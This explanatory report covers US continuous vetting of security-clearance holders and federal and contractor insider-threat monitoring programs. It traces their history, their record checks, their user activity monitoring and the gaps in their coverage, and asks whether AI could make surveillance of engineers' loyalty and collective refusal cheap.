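# Continuous vetting and insider-threat monitoring of cleared staff, and whether AI makes loyalty surveillance cheap

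## Clearances, periodic checks and the question about refusal

Continuous vetting means running ongoing automated checks on records about people who hold US security clearances, such as their arrests, debts and foreign travel. Federal agencies also run insider-threat programs, which combine such records with monitoring of what staff do on government computers, to find anyone who might use authorised access to cause harm. Both took their present form after 2010. Before then, the government relied mainly on an investigator looking into each cleared person's life once every five, ten or fifteen years. Because the newer system covers several million people, it provides useful evidence on whether artificial intelligence could make it cheap for people in power to watch the loyalty of the engineers they depend on.

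### What a clearance is and who holds one

A security clearance is a formal finding that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. The government defines the three levels by the harm a leak would do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Tighter rules apply to Sensitive Compartmented Information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods, and to Special Access Programs, which are highly sensitive projects. A clearance only makes someone eligible for access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), a primer for Congress. To open a particular file, the holder must also need its contents for the job (the "need to know") and have signed a nondisclosure agreement.

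On October 1, 2019, 4,243,937 people held security clearances, according to the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets clearance policy. No later full count was public in October 2023, though a Pentagon official had testified that March to about the same number. Of the 2019 total, about 2.9 million worked directly for the government as military personnel or civilians, and just over a million worked for contractors. ODNI's records do not show which group the rest belonged to. About a third of the total were eligible for Top Secret access, and 1.3 million had no current access to classified information but held eligibility in case their post suddenly required it.

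A person can apply for a clearance only after a federal agency decides that a job needs access to classified information and sponsors them for it. With few exceptions, applicants must be US citizens. (The president, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices need no clearance, but congressional staff do.) The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, on matters such as past addresses, schooling, debts, arrests and foreign travel.

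Next comes the background investigation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of Defense, carries out about 95 percent of these investigations, and their depth depends on the clearance level. In 2013 an investigation for a Secret clearance consisted mostly of record and credit checks, and investigators interviewed the applicant only in the 20 to 25 percent of cases where something needed clarifying. In 2023 DCSA charged other agencies $420 for a Secret-level investigation and $5,410 for a Top Secret one, which roughly reflects the difference in labour.

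Investigators only gather facts. In the next step, called adjudication, a federal employee weighs the file against 13 published guidelines and decides whether to grant, keep, suspend or revoke the clearance. The guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, money, alcohol, drugs, crime and misuse of computer systems, among other things. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the research organisation RAND, explains that very little disqualifies a person automatically, and that adjudicators consider how serious and how recent a problem was and whether the person disclosed it. Denials and revocations are rare. They made up 10,500 of about 850,000 decisions in fiscal 2013, or 1.2 percent, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Internal Review of the Washington Navy Yard Shooting* (2013). People who are denied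 a clearance or lose one can appeal inside the agency, but courts generally do not review the outcome.

### Periodic reinvestigation

The rules used to call for a periodic reinvestigation of clearance holders every five years for Top Secret, every ten for Secret and every fifteen for Confidential. An investigator repeated the record checks and might interview the holder and people who knew them, and an adjudicator then reviewed the file again. A careful investigator also confirmed past jobs with the employer and tracked down acquaintances the holder had not named.

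Between checks, the government depended on people to report problems. Commanders and contractors had a duty to pass on adverse information, and the Department of Defense received about 45,000 incident reports a year, on matters such as bankruptcies, drink-driving arrests and security violations. That was about one report for every hundred of the 4.6 million people then eligible. Most came from the person concerned, and people with something serious to hide had little reason to report themselves. The Pentagon's reviewers heard that colleagues and managers were also reluctant to "ruin a career" over something that might prove minor. When the reviewers asked a Navy official why nobody had recorded one sailor's arrests, the official said, "We like to give people the benefit of the doubt."

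An Army trial gives some idea of how much this arrangement missed. Software checked 3,370 soldiers, civilian employees and contractor staff against government and commercial databases and found unreported derogatory information on 731 of them (21.7 percent). Much of this information was minor, so that figure overstates the problem. The Army opened 176 reinvestigations and found serious problems (drug abuse, domestic abuse, bad finances) in 99 cases, about 3 percent of the people in the trial. It revoked 55 clearances and suspended access for the other 44. The Army had not learned of any of these 99 cases through the ordinary reports.

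The obvious remedy was to reinvestigate more often, and new federal standards in December 2012 set a five-year interval for every level. But agencies could not keep up even with the old schedule. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2017), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that 84 percent of agencies met the 195-day target for finishing reinvestigations in at least three of the four quarters of fiscal 2012, but only 22 percent did in fiscal 2016. The Department of Defense expected the more frequent reinvestigations to cost it $1.8 billion over five years. Assessors also rated 31 percent of the investigations in fiscal 2013 as inadequate or incomplete.

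### Three breaches

The Pentagon had been testing automated record checks since the early 2000s. Three events turned a research project into policy.

In May 2010 the Army arrested Specialist Chelsea Manning (then Bradley Manning), who had given WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret material, more classified documents than anyone had leaked to the public before. In the months before the arrest, Manning had emotional and physical outbursts, voiced discontent with the Army and the government, and ignored basic security rules. The case led President Obama to require monitoring of classified networks under Executive Order 13587 of 2011.

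On September 16, 2013, Aaron Alexis, a contractor's employee with a Secret clearance, entered the Washington Navy Yard on a valid pass and shot and killed 12 people. He had kept his clearance despite two arrests while in the Navy, which his command never recorded, and weeks of complaints about hearing voices and being attacked with microwaves. His next reinvestigation was not due until about 2017.

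In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, made public some of the classified documents he had taken. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) puts the number he took at more than 1.5 million. The reinvestigation for his security clearance had ended in May 2011 and found nothing adverse, but the investigator had not tried to confirm his earlier job at the CIA or speak to his supervisors there, and had found no character references other than his mother and his girlfriend.

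In March 2014 the defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, ordered automated checks that would "continuously pull information" about cleared staff from police and other databases. Marcel Lettre, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, told reporters that reviewing staff every five or ten years limited the department's ability to see how a trusted insider might turn into a threat (U.S. Department of Defense, *Defense Department Press Briefing on Implementation Plans*, 2014).

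That reasoning fits some of the three cases better than others. A database check can pick up arrests like Alexis's, but it can't pick up his delusions or Manning's outbursts, even though people nearby had seen the outbursts. Snowden had gone through a full reinvestigation about fourteen months before he began copying files in bulk, so his case is better evidence of careless vetting than of long gaps between checks. The Pentagon's own reviewers cautioned that, even without the faults they had found, the clearance process was not a tool for preventing violence like Alexis's.

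### Reinvestigation, vetting and monitoring

Three practices are easy to confuse, because all of them aim at people who already hold a clearance.

Periodic reinvestigation is a human inquiry into a person's life at long intervals. The review of Snowden that ended in 2011 is an example.

Continuous vetting is the ongoing, automated search of records about a person's life. Lettre told reporters in 2014 that it would start with the same inputs as a reinvestigation but check them far more often. The sources now include criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records, according to DCSA's web page *Continuous Vetting*. When the software finds something, it alerts a person to look into it, but an alert is not a finding of wrongdoing. On July 31, 2021, DCSA received an alert about an arrest warrant for attempted murder, over an incident the day before. The agency confirmed it and told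 the person's security manager and the police, and the person was arrested. In the U.S. Air Force's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*, an official estimates that the person's next reinvestigation was five and a half years away.

The gap was not unusual, even though officials naturally pick their best case to tell. DCSA (2021) told contractors that it was learning of problems with Secret clearance holders seven years and one month before their next reinvestigation, and with Top Secret holders two years and seven months before theirs. Under Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform begun in 2018, continuous vetting replaces periodic reinvestigation altogether. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025) cites the council in charge as saying that everyone in a national security position is now enrolled. Self-reporting continues, and DCSA (2026) guidance still has contractors' cleared staff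 update their questionnaire every five years.

User activity monitoring records and analyses what an identified person does on an employer's computers and networks, not their debts or arrests. The glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology describes it as a capability to observe and record someone's actions "at any time, on any device accessing U.S. Government information". Snowden's copying shows its purpose. In 2012 he used two common download tools to collect pages in bulk from classified networks. The only person known to have remarked on it at the time was a fellow administrator, who noticed how full Snowden's personal drive was, asked about it and got an answer that fitted his job. Monitoring software could log the same downloads under his name and alert an analyst. Of the three practices, it is the only one that can capture what colleagues write to each other at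 work.

### The question about refusal

Clearances, periodic checks and continuous monitoring all exist to protect secrets and the people who work near them. They also matter to a debate about political power.

One side of that debate starts from the fact that no ruler governs alone. Rulers need people who know how to carry out their orders, and in a state that runs on computers, including AI systems, many of those people are engineers. A ruler can dismiss one engineer who objects, but may lose a system by dismissing most of the people who understand it. On this view, rulers will always depend on technical staff, and the power of those staff to refuse together is a check that does not depend on law. Collective refusal is a joint decision by staff to withhold work, by petition, stoppage or resignation, that is effective because many act together.

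The other side replies that a collective refusal has to form before it can work. People with doubts must find out that others share them, and they do so by talking, often on systems their employer owns. A ruler who could spot the doubters at that stage might reassign or dismiss them while they were still few and unsure of each other. Finding them across a whole workforce used to take many informers and clerks. If AI could do the reading and listening instead, the cost might fall far enough for a ruler to watch everybody all the time, and collective refusal would no longer be a check on the ruler's power.

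The reply describes loyalty surveillance, which is monitoring meant to learn whether staff will keep obeying a leader or project, as distinct from whether they will protect secrets. Someone may do one without the other, as when an engineer guards every classified file but refuses to build something, or obeys every order while selling documents. An unpaid debt bears on whether someone might sell secrets, while a private message that reads "I don't think we should be doing this" bears on obedience.

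In practice, signs of an insider threat can overlap with ordinary workplace dissent. The Pentagon's reviewers compared Manning, Alexis and Nidal Hasan, an Army major who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Among other similarities, they noted that all three had either behaved strangely or "telegraphed their personal dissatisfaction with their employers". Most petitions and strikes also begin with dissatisfaction with an employer.

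## Continuous vetting: automated checks on a cleared person's records

An invented but ordinary case shows how continuous vetting works. A software engineer at a defence contractor received a Secret clearance in 2020 and, under the old ten-year rule, would not have been investigated again until 2030. Police arrest the engineer for drink-driving one Saturday night in October 2026, and on Monday the engineer goes to work and tells nobody about it.

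### The duty to report

The engineer has already broken a rule by keeping quiet. Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3), which the Director of National Intelligence signed in December 2016, requires clearance holders to report certain life events, including arrests. Staff used to disclose many such events only at their next reinvestigation. Now they must report them "as they occur", according to *Important Information for Security Clearance Holders*, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) notice to employees.

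The duty to report covers much more than crime. When the directive took effect in June 2017, the Defense Logistics Agency told its staff to report all private foreign travel before they left. The one exception was an unexpected crossing into Mexico or Canada, which they could report up to five days after returning. In *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also asks about trouble with customs officers and any concern that somebody was following the traveller.

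Contractors became subject to the same requirements in February 2021. According to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, they have more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 sites, and the Pentagon acknowledged early on that reporting every foreign trip individually would be a burden.

Automated checks catch some of what people don't disclose. If an alert arrives about an arrest that the engineer never reported, the adjudicator has to weigh both the offence and the failure to report it.

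### Enrolment and the records searched

The engineer's sponsoring agency set up the checks by entering personal details into a vetting system, which officials call enrolment. ODNI's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2021), the official notice for the system ODNI runs for other agencies, lists these details. They include names, date and place of birth, Social Security number, passport information, present and past addresses, and personal email addresses and phone numbers. The software uses these details to find the right person in other organisations' databases.

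It searches seven kinds of record:

- the person's current clearance status
- terrorism records
- criminal records
- government records of suspicious financial activity
- credit bureau files
- foreign travel records
- public records, which commercial firms collect and sell.

Some of these searches run daily and others monthly, depending on the database, according to GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2021). At the time of that audit, the government had two main systems. ODNI's was on a classified network and covered all seven kinds of record. DCSA's, called Mirador, covered at least three, and the Department of Defense was enrolling its people in both.

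The criminal check matters most for the engineer, and its newest part is an FBI service called Rap Back (short for "Record of Arrest and Prosecution Back"). The FBI keeps a cleared person's fingerprints on file. When police fingerprint the engineer after the arrest and send in the prints, the FBI can match them to the stored set and notify the vetting agency almost at once. An arrest without fingerprinting would not trigger a notice, so the agency would have to learn of it from another record.

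Rap Back has been slow to reach contractors. ODNI and the federal personnel office made it a requirement in January 2021, but DCSA (2026) did not announce a general rollout to industry until February 2026, after a pilot. The rollout would start on April 1, 2026, with people whose fingerprints DCSA had collected since May 2018, including the engineer. People with older prints at the FBI would follow. DCSA had not yet set a date for staff with no prints on file, and their employers might have to pay for fingerprinting. Contractors must give all their cleared employees the FBI's notice about the service, but employees do not have to sign it.

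### From a record to a decision

Before producing an alert, the software checks a new record against what ODNI calls "business rules", which are fixed conditions for deciding what is relevant to a clearance. ODNI's notice does not give the thresholds, but a rule might flag any new arrest and ignore a debt below a certain sum. This kind of filtering works without artificial intelligence because police, banks and border officers have already turned events into standard entries that a computer can compare.

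The alert goes to a personnel security officer, who has to confirm that it concerns the right person. This has taken a lot of work. CIA officials told GAO that less than one percent of the alerts from one criminal-records check were relevant to their staff. By April 2021 they had closed only about a quarter of all the alerts they had received. Searches on names and birth dates can easily confuse two people. Fingerprints should reduce that problem, but GAO did not test whether they had.

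After the officer confirms the match, the next step is to decide whether the record calls for further investigation under federal standards. For a drink-driving arrest, an investigator might get the police report and ask the engineer for an explanation. An adjudicator then reviews the results under the same published guidelines used for new clearances and decides whether the engineer keeps their clearance.

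Software now makes some adjudication decisions by itself. A service called eVetting approves cases that have no issues or only low-risk ones. The government wants 68 agencies to use it, and 39 had adopted it by mid-2026. A concealed arrest is unlikely to qualify for automatic approval, so a person would almost certainly decide the engineer's case.

Waiting for that person can cause problems too. LaToya Coleman of the contractor MANTECH said unresolved alerts had delayed employees' moves into new positions or programs (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). She asked DCSA to publish expected processing times and to let company security officers help resolve alerts. The delays may get worse because the number of alerts awaiting investigation at DCSA tripled in the spring of 2026.

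The engineer may also find it hard to see what the system holds, because ODNI has exempted it from parts of the Privacy Act, the law that normally lets people inspect and correct federal records about themselves. The system keeps enrolment details but holds search results only until it has delivered them to the agency. ODNI may pass records on for other purposes, including criminal investigations, counterintelligence and another agency's decision about whether to keep an employee.

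### From a supplement to a replacement

The government took about sixteen years to turn the idea into this process. GAO found in 2017 that full implementation had been delayed since 2010, and that ODNI had still not settled what continuous evaluation, as officials then called it, would include. The first government-wide requirement, in December 2016, was only that agencies run a credit check and an FBI criminal history check on at least 5 percent of their staff eligible for Top Secret information.

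Security Executive Agent Directive 6 (SEAD 6) made this standing policy on January 12, 2018. The directive and its guidelines set out the seven kinds of record and each agency's responsibilities. An agency could build its own system or subscribe to another agency's. At that stage, agencies ran the checks between reinvestigations. The Commerce Department's *Continuous Evaluation*, a web page for its staff, explained that the new process "does not replace" the established ones.

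Two months later, officials began Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform run by an interagency body called the Performance Accountability Council. The new aim was to end periodic reinvestigation and extend continuous vetting to the whole federal workforce, in stages that the council calls maturity states.

| Stage | Main guidance | What agencies must check | Effect on periodic reinvestigation | Original deadline |
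|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | December 2016 | Credit and criminal history, for a sample of staff | None: the checks are an addition | September 2017 |
| 1.25 | January 2021 | Clearance status, terrorism and criminal records | Agencies can postpone it | September 2021 |
| 1.5 | February 2020 | All seven kinds of record, plus the agency's own information | The checks count as a reinvestigation | September 2022 |
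| 2.0 | Policies complete in July 2024 | Automated checks, the agency's own information, and investigation at set times or after certain events | The checks replace it | Fiscal 2024 |

The 1.25 standard came later than 1.5 because officials added it after seeing that many agencies could not meet 1.5, which was harder. By March 2021, only five agencies had reached 1.5, according to GAO.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) says all national security staff had moved to continuous vetting by the end of 2022. In December 2024, David Cattler, then DCSA's director, said roughly four million clearance holders were enrolled, according to Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says*.

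### Enrolment in mid-2026

At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped selling periodic reinvestigations to other agencies. With a few exceptions, it now only enrols people in continuous vetting. Agencies had almost stopped using reinvestigations by then. They scheduled 7,716 in the first three months of 2025 but only 73 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report, FY2026 Quarter 3*. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics, FY2026-Q3* explains that, until new products are ready, investigators still use the old format when there is a serious alert to look into, rather than on a fixed schedule.

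By that quarter, agencies had enrolled 78 percent of the people the reform will eventually cover, up from 72 percent nine months earlier. The council's chart shows between 4.4 and 5 million people. Since the national security staff were already enrolled, those still to be added do less sensitive work.

Many of them hold "non-sensitive public trust" positions, in which a person could damage confidence in the government by abusing the job but could not harm national security. Defense One gives an estimate of one million such people. The share enrolled rose from 27 percent in the last quarter of fiscal 2025 to 35 percent, stalled there because several large agencies had trouble enrolling so many staff, and then reached 54 percent in the third quarter of fiscal 2026.

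The timetable has slipped. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Implementation Strategy Endorsement* (2022) set fiscal 2024 as the deadline for getting everybody into stage 2.0. The council later set a deadline of September 2025 for enrolling all public-trust staff, and missed that too. It now expects to enrol most of them by the end of 2026, and its supplemental metrics set the end of 2027 as the deadline for the rest. Low-risk staff are due to start joining in the summer of 2027, and full enrolment is planned for September 2028.

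In its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report, FY2026 Quarter 2*, the Performance Accountability Council rated its progress on managing risk as "Poor", the second-lowest of five grades, which it gives when work falls significantly short of targets or milestones. The council attributed the grade to delays in enhancing continuous vetting, which limited its effectiveness. It had lowered the grade from "Fair" one quarter earlier because adoption was "too slow".

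Most of the remaining delay is due to one computer system, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS). The council expects to move national security staff, who are still at stage 1.5, to 2.0 in fiscal 2028, but only if NBIS gains the necessary features. The Department of Defense began building NBIS in 2016 and planned to have it fully working by 2019. In late 2023 the department admitted that it could not deliver the system as planned and drew up a new schedule. The latest goal is to finish development in fiscal 2027. In a 2026 audit, GAO found that the program still had no reliable schedule and would probably keep missing milestones.

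### What agencies gained, and what nobody has measured

The council's main evidence of benefit is that continuous vetting finds problems sooner. In its 2025 report, the council cites much the same gains that DCSA announced in 2021, about three years for Top Secret holders and seven for Secret holders. In the engineer's case the gain would be about four years, because the arrest would otherwise have stayed hidden until 2030.

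These averages mostly reflect the length of the old intervals. If problems arose evenly over a ten-year interval, the next reinvestigation would come an average of five years after each problem, or two and a half years with a five-year interval. Any system that checks records every month would therefore appear to save years, whether it found serious crimes or late credit card payments. The comparison also leaves out problems that people would have reported themselves before the next reinvestigation.

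A better measure is how many previously unreported matters the checks reveal. The council's quarterly metrics count "actionable" alerts about new matters separately from alerts about matters that the person concerned or someone else had already reported. In late 2025 there were about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a job site for cleared workers that cites the council's figures. For four million people, that would be about 45,000 a quarter. The Department of Defense used to receive about that many incident reports in a whole year, for a similar number of people. The two counts are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the checks find a good deal that the old reporting system missed.

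It is much harder to tell how much of this information matters. The council's metrics include the number of alerts but not how many ended with someone losing a clearance. In 2017 GAO recommended that ODNI develop measures of how well continuous evaluation worked, and ODNI agreed. In 2019 ODNI officials told GAO that they could not measure this accurately until the system was fully in place. In 2021 they were still waiting for data, although more than 300,000 people had been in ODNI's own system since 2019. GAO then suggested that Congress consider requiring ODNI to develop the measures.

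A later GAO audit of seven agencies found that 86 percent of the continuous vetting data they reported for the third quarter of fiscal 2024 was inaccurate or incomplete. Enrolment figures can also overstate how many people are being vetted. DCSA's director confirmed to GAO in 2025 that not everyone enrolled was undergoing continuous vetting. The chairman and the senior Democrat of a House subcommittee had raised a similar concern about national security staff in December 2024.

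Agencies are fairly positive about continuous vetting. GAO surveyed 45 of them in 2024, and at least 31 volunteered that continuous vetting or the related record checks had reduced risk, saved money, improved efficiency or helped in some other way. Many valued getting information about their staff in close to real time. But 42 of the 43 agencies to which the question applied had found it hard to adapt their computer systems to the reform. Contractors benefited less, partly because the alerts go to the government. An estimated 35 percent of them had at least some difficulty getting information about investigations that followed an alert.

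The evidence suggests that continuous vetting reveals recorded events much sooner, and that it reveals many that people had not disclosed. No public measure shows whether it has prevented leaks, espionage or violence.

### What the record checks miss

Every database in the system relies on an institution to record an event, such as an arrest, a missed loan payment or a border crossing. Opinions, conversations and intentions normally go unrecorded. Someone who has decided to copy classified files, but has paid every bill and broken no law, therefore has the same kind of record as a loyal colleague.

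The seven searches also would not have picked up the conversation if the engineer had spent that Saturday night telling two colleagues that their team should refuse to build a new system. Nor would they pick up a private petition, or an agreement among forty people to resign on the same day. The software looks up one person at a time, and nothing in ODNI's description suggests that it searches for people who are acting together.

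Dissent can still leave indirect traces. If police arrested the engineer at a demonstration, the alert would look much like any other arrest alert, and the follow-up investigation would reveal the political setting. Employees who stopped work without pay for several months might miss loan payments and appear in the credit check. Public records have the least clear limits of any category, because their coverage depends on what the commercial suppliers collect. But such traces are unreliable and usually late, so a manager who waited for them would learn of a refusal after it had started.

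Stage 1.5 can also bring in more revealing material than the seven record searches, because agencies must add relevant information of their own. GAO gives user activity monitoring as an example. A message the engineer typed to a colleague on a work computer could therefore reach the same security officer who handles the arrest alert.

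## Insider-threat programs: monitoring what staff do on their computers

Suppose the engineer, back at work, types a message to a colleague saying their team should refuse to build the new system. No record check would find the message, but software on the engineer's computer might copy it and send it to an insider-threat program. Whether that happens depends on which network the engineer is using, who runs that network and what the program's staff have set the software to look for.

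### The order and the minimum standards

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 on October 7, 2011, a little over sixteen months after Manning's arrest. The order covers every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks, and everyone who uses those networks, including contractors. It requires each agency head to name a senior official to oversee the sharing and protection of classified information (*Executive Order 13587*, 2011). Each agency must also run a program to detect and prevent insider threats, report each year on its compliance, and let outsiders assess it.

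The order divided the central work among four bodies. A steering committee, led by the White House budget office and the president's national security staff, sets goals and reports to the president. A small Classified Information Sharing and Safeguarding Office supports the committee. The secretary of defense and the director of the National Security Agency are jointly responsible for technical standards. The fourth body, now called the National Insider Threat Task Force, writes the government-wide policy, helps agencies carry it out and assesses their programs. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence chair the task force.

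The task force had a year to issue binding standards. Obama approved the National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards on November 21, 2012, about six weeks late. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) sorts the 26 standards into six groups.

| Group | What each agency must do |
|---|---|
| Senior official | Name someone to run the program, write a policy within 180 days and report to the agency head every year |
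| Program staff | Train them in counterintelligence, privacy law and the rules for referring cases |
| Access to information | Give program staff regular access to security, network and personnel files |
| Monitoring | Have the technical means to monitor what users do on all classified networks |
| Awareness | Teach cleared staff the signs of an insider threat within 30 days, then every year |
| Analysis and response | Bring the information together, document each case and resolve it promptly |

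The access rule, reprinted in full in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*, covers polygraph reports, travel records, financial disclosures, payroll files, disciplinary files and requests for permission to do outside work. Agencies must consult their lawyers and civil liberties officials, and the order forbids the bodies it created from trying to deter or detect lawful whistleblowing.

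Agencies have a lot of freedom in how they meet the standards, so a program at a small agency may look very different from one at the CIA. By 2024 the task force had assessed the progress of more than 97 agencies.

### How the duty reached contractors

Snowden and Alexis both worked for contractors, but the order put its duties on agencies. To reach companies, the government had to change the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM), the rules companies must follow to handle classified information. DCSA's notice to companies, *Information on Pending Insider-Threat Program Requirements for Industry*, announced that the change would require them to set up programs, train staff and monitor network activity.

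The change took effect in May 2016. Companies had until November 30 of that year, more than five years after the order, to adopt a written plan, according to DCSA's *ISL 2016-02* (2016). The plan had to cover how they would gather and report any credible sign of an insider threat that fell under the 13 guidelines adjudicators use. Contractors therefore look for much the same things as clearance investigators. The manual became a federal regulation on February 24, 2021, according to Boston College's staff guidance, *Insider Threats Program*.

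Under the current rules, set out in DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter* (2026), a company must appoint an employee to run the program who is a US citizen and holds a clearance as high as the facility's own. The company must train cleared employees before they get access to classified information and once a year afterwards, and must inspect its own program annually. DCSA checks whether the company complies. Companies must also monitor user activity on any classified computer system, as stated in NRC's *Insider Threat Program for Licensees*, which is written for the nuclear firms that NRC regulates.

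Contractors' staff often work on another organization's network, which complicates who should monitor them. When they work in a government building on an agency's classified network, the agency or its network provider must monitor them. The company is responsible for monitoring staff on its own classified systems. The task force's 2024 guide advises agencies to agree with the industrial security authorities on how they will monitor contractors and how a company's program will work with the agency's.

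### What the software must be able to record

The 2012 standards require agencies to be able to monitor users, but leave the technical details to Directive 504 of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSSD 504). The committee, the interagency body that sets security rules for classified and military systems, issued the directive in February 2014 and a newer version in September 2021. Neither version is public; the National Insider Threat Task Force's *NITTF Policy & Legal* page marks the directive "For Official Use Only".

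The task force did publish the main terms of the 2014 version in a short bulletin, the National Insider Threat Task Force's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM*. User activity monitoring, under the definition that NIST also uses, has two purposes: to detect insider threats and to support authorised investigations. The directive calls for five minimum technical capabilities:

- keystroke monitoring
- capture of full application content, such as email, chat, and data that a user imports or exports
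- screen capture
- file shadowing, which means tracking a document even after somebody renames or moves it
- attribution of all this data to a specific user.

File shadowing counters attempts to hide a secret document by giving it a dull name and moving it to a folder nobody checks. Keystroke monitoring can preserve a sentence that its writer deleted before sending. These tools could easily record the engineer's message to the colleague and any angrier first draft.

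A government glossary from 2022 still takes the definition from the directive, so the 2021 revision did not remove it. The committee has not made public whether it added to the five capabilities in 2021.

### From a keystroke to a referral

A small program on each computer, called an agent, collects the data. Everfox's datasheet *EverShield User Activity Monitoring (UAM)* (2025) lists all keystrokes, communication channels, the applications a person runs, and removable drives and other attached devices among what its product monitors. Some products collect less about most people. DTEX's *Proactive Insider Risk Management for the Public Sector* (2024) describes software that keeps metadata on everyone, meaning which programs, files and windows a person used and when, rather than what they wrote. The software adds screen and keystroke capture for particular devices, applications or rules, or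 once staff have marked someone as a person of interest. Both documents are sales material, so they are better evidence of how the products collect data than of how well the products catch anyone.

No office could read everything its staff type, so the next step is to decide which activity deserves attention. The 2012 policy describes "triggers", conditions that make the software flag an event. A trigger might fire when someone plugs in a removable drive, prints late at night or searches for a project they do not work on. It could also fire on a phrase, since searching messages for "refuse to build" is technically no harder than searching for the code name of a secret project. At the Defense Department, the insider-threat program of each component (a military service or defense agency, for example) controls how its tools are configured and used, after consulting the component's chief information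 officer.

Fixed triggers miss behaviour that is only suspicious because it is unusual for that person. The task force's bulletin therefore calls for agencies to feed the data into an analysis system that can identify anomalous behaviour. A common way to do this is to compare people with their own past and with colleagues in similar jobs. The simplest version measures how far today's figure lies from the average, in standard deviations:

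z = (today's figure − average) / standard deviation

Suppose the engineer opens 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10, and opens 90 on Thursday. The score is (90 − 40) / 10 = 5, far above a typical cut-off of 3, so the software produces an alert. But the project has a deadline on Friday, and the engineer's colleagues open an average of 85 files each on Thursday, with a standard deviation of 15. The engineer's score relative to them is 0.33, well below the cut-off.

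A person who has always opened 300 files a day looks normal against their own history but very unusual beside colleagues who open 40. Someone who increases their downloads slowly enough also raises their own average, so the increase doesn't look unusual against their history. The comparison with colleagues depends on which colleagues are chosen. System administrators like Snowden have unusual habits for good reasons, and if most of a team began discussing a refusal in the same week, nobody on the team would stand out.

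An analyst then looks at the alert, along with whatever the software captured around that time, and tries to work out what happened. Most departures from routine have innocent explanations. Analysts see very private material, so the minimum standards require agencies to limit access to it. Everfox also sells an audit log of what the operators do, which it calls "watch the watcher".

If the analyst still has doubts, an office often called a hub combines the computer data with other files. The Department of Defense's *The DoD Insider Threat Program* (2024), the instruction that governs the military's programs, requires a hub in every component. These hubs can draw on personnel and security files, police and inspector general records, polygraph results, reports about workplace violence, and publicly or commercially available information. They can also use "command climate" assessments, which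 examine conditions and morale in a unit.

The engineer's arrest for drink-driving, bad performance review and message about refusing to build something may each look minor to the office that holds the record. A hub analyst sees all three together, and could read them as signs of a troubled employee who might do harm, or of an ordinary employee with a drinking problem and an objection to a project.

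The hub only carries out a preliminary review. If a threat seems possible, it refers the matter to another office, such as security, counterintelligence, the inspector general or the police. In the Defense Department, possible crimes go to criminal investigators and signs of foreign links to military counterintelligence. Cases that reach a set threshold also go into a shared database that DCSA runs. The response can be a criminal case or an administrative step, such as a review of the person's clearance. The office that acts has to tell the hub what it did.

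### The signs that staff learn to report

Software is only one source of leads. Cleared staff must also report colleagues who worry them, and they learn what to look for in their yearly training.

The Cyber Awareness Challenge, an online course that Defense Department staff take, lists signs of a possible insider threat. Some are acts, such as mishandling classified information, showing an unusual interest in it, hiding foreign contacts or travel, and committing crimes. Another is sudden unexplained wealth. The rest describe someone's life or state of mind: divorce, bereavement, money trouble, untreated mental illness, constant difficulty getting on with people, hostile or vindictive behaviour, and divided loyalty.

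An FBI brochure for employers lists acts such as taking company material home without permission. It also lists personal factors that may lead someone to spy, including a lack of recognition, disagreements with colleagues or managers, dissatisfaction with the job and a pending layoff.

Companies use similar lists. The *Insider Risk Policy* (2026) of Trellix, a security software firm, groups its indicators under seven headings. Four concern money, alcohol and drugs, crime, and breaches of security rules. The other three are technical activity, personal conduct, and "Professional Lifecycle & Performance".

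One can reasonably argue for monitoring mood and grievance. Manning's outbursts came before anyone knew about the leak, and a program that responds only after documents are stolen is too late to prevent the theft. But resentment of a manager is very common and espionage is very rare, so nearly everyone who shows these signs is harmless. Mood and grievance also overlap with dissent more than other signs do.

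### Where monitoring stops

The minimum standards require monitoring only on classified networks. According to the task force's 2024 guide, CNSSD 504 extends this requirement to unclassified systems that hold information about weapons or military operations. Agencies may monitor other unclassified networks, where staff do much of their ordinary email and chat, but don't have to. All cleared employees sign an agreement accepting that the agency may monitor what they do on any of its networks, classified or not, and may later rely on what it finds to prosecute them, review their clearance or take administrative action. Banners on both kinds of network repeat the warning.

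The Defense Department had a user activity monitoring program on its main unclassified network, but an August 2023 memorandum ordered a stand-down. The December 2024 instruction incorporated that memorandum and now requires components to use "cyber monitoring capabilities" on unclassified systems according to their own priorities and assessment of risk. Full user activity monitoring is still required on classified systems, including contractors'.

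Monitoring mostly does not extend to private devices. The definition in CNSSD 504 covers any device that accesses government information, so it could include a personal phone used for work email. It does not cover two engineers discussing a project they dislike over a private messaging service on their own phones. That conversation can still reach a hub if one of them reports the other or if somebody posts about it in public.

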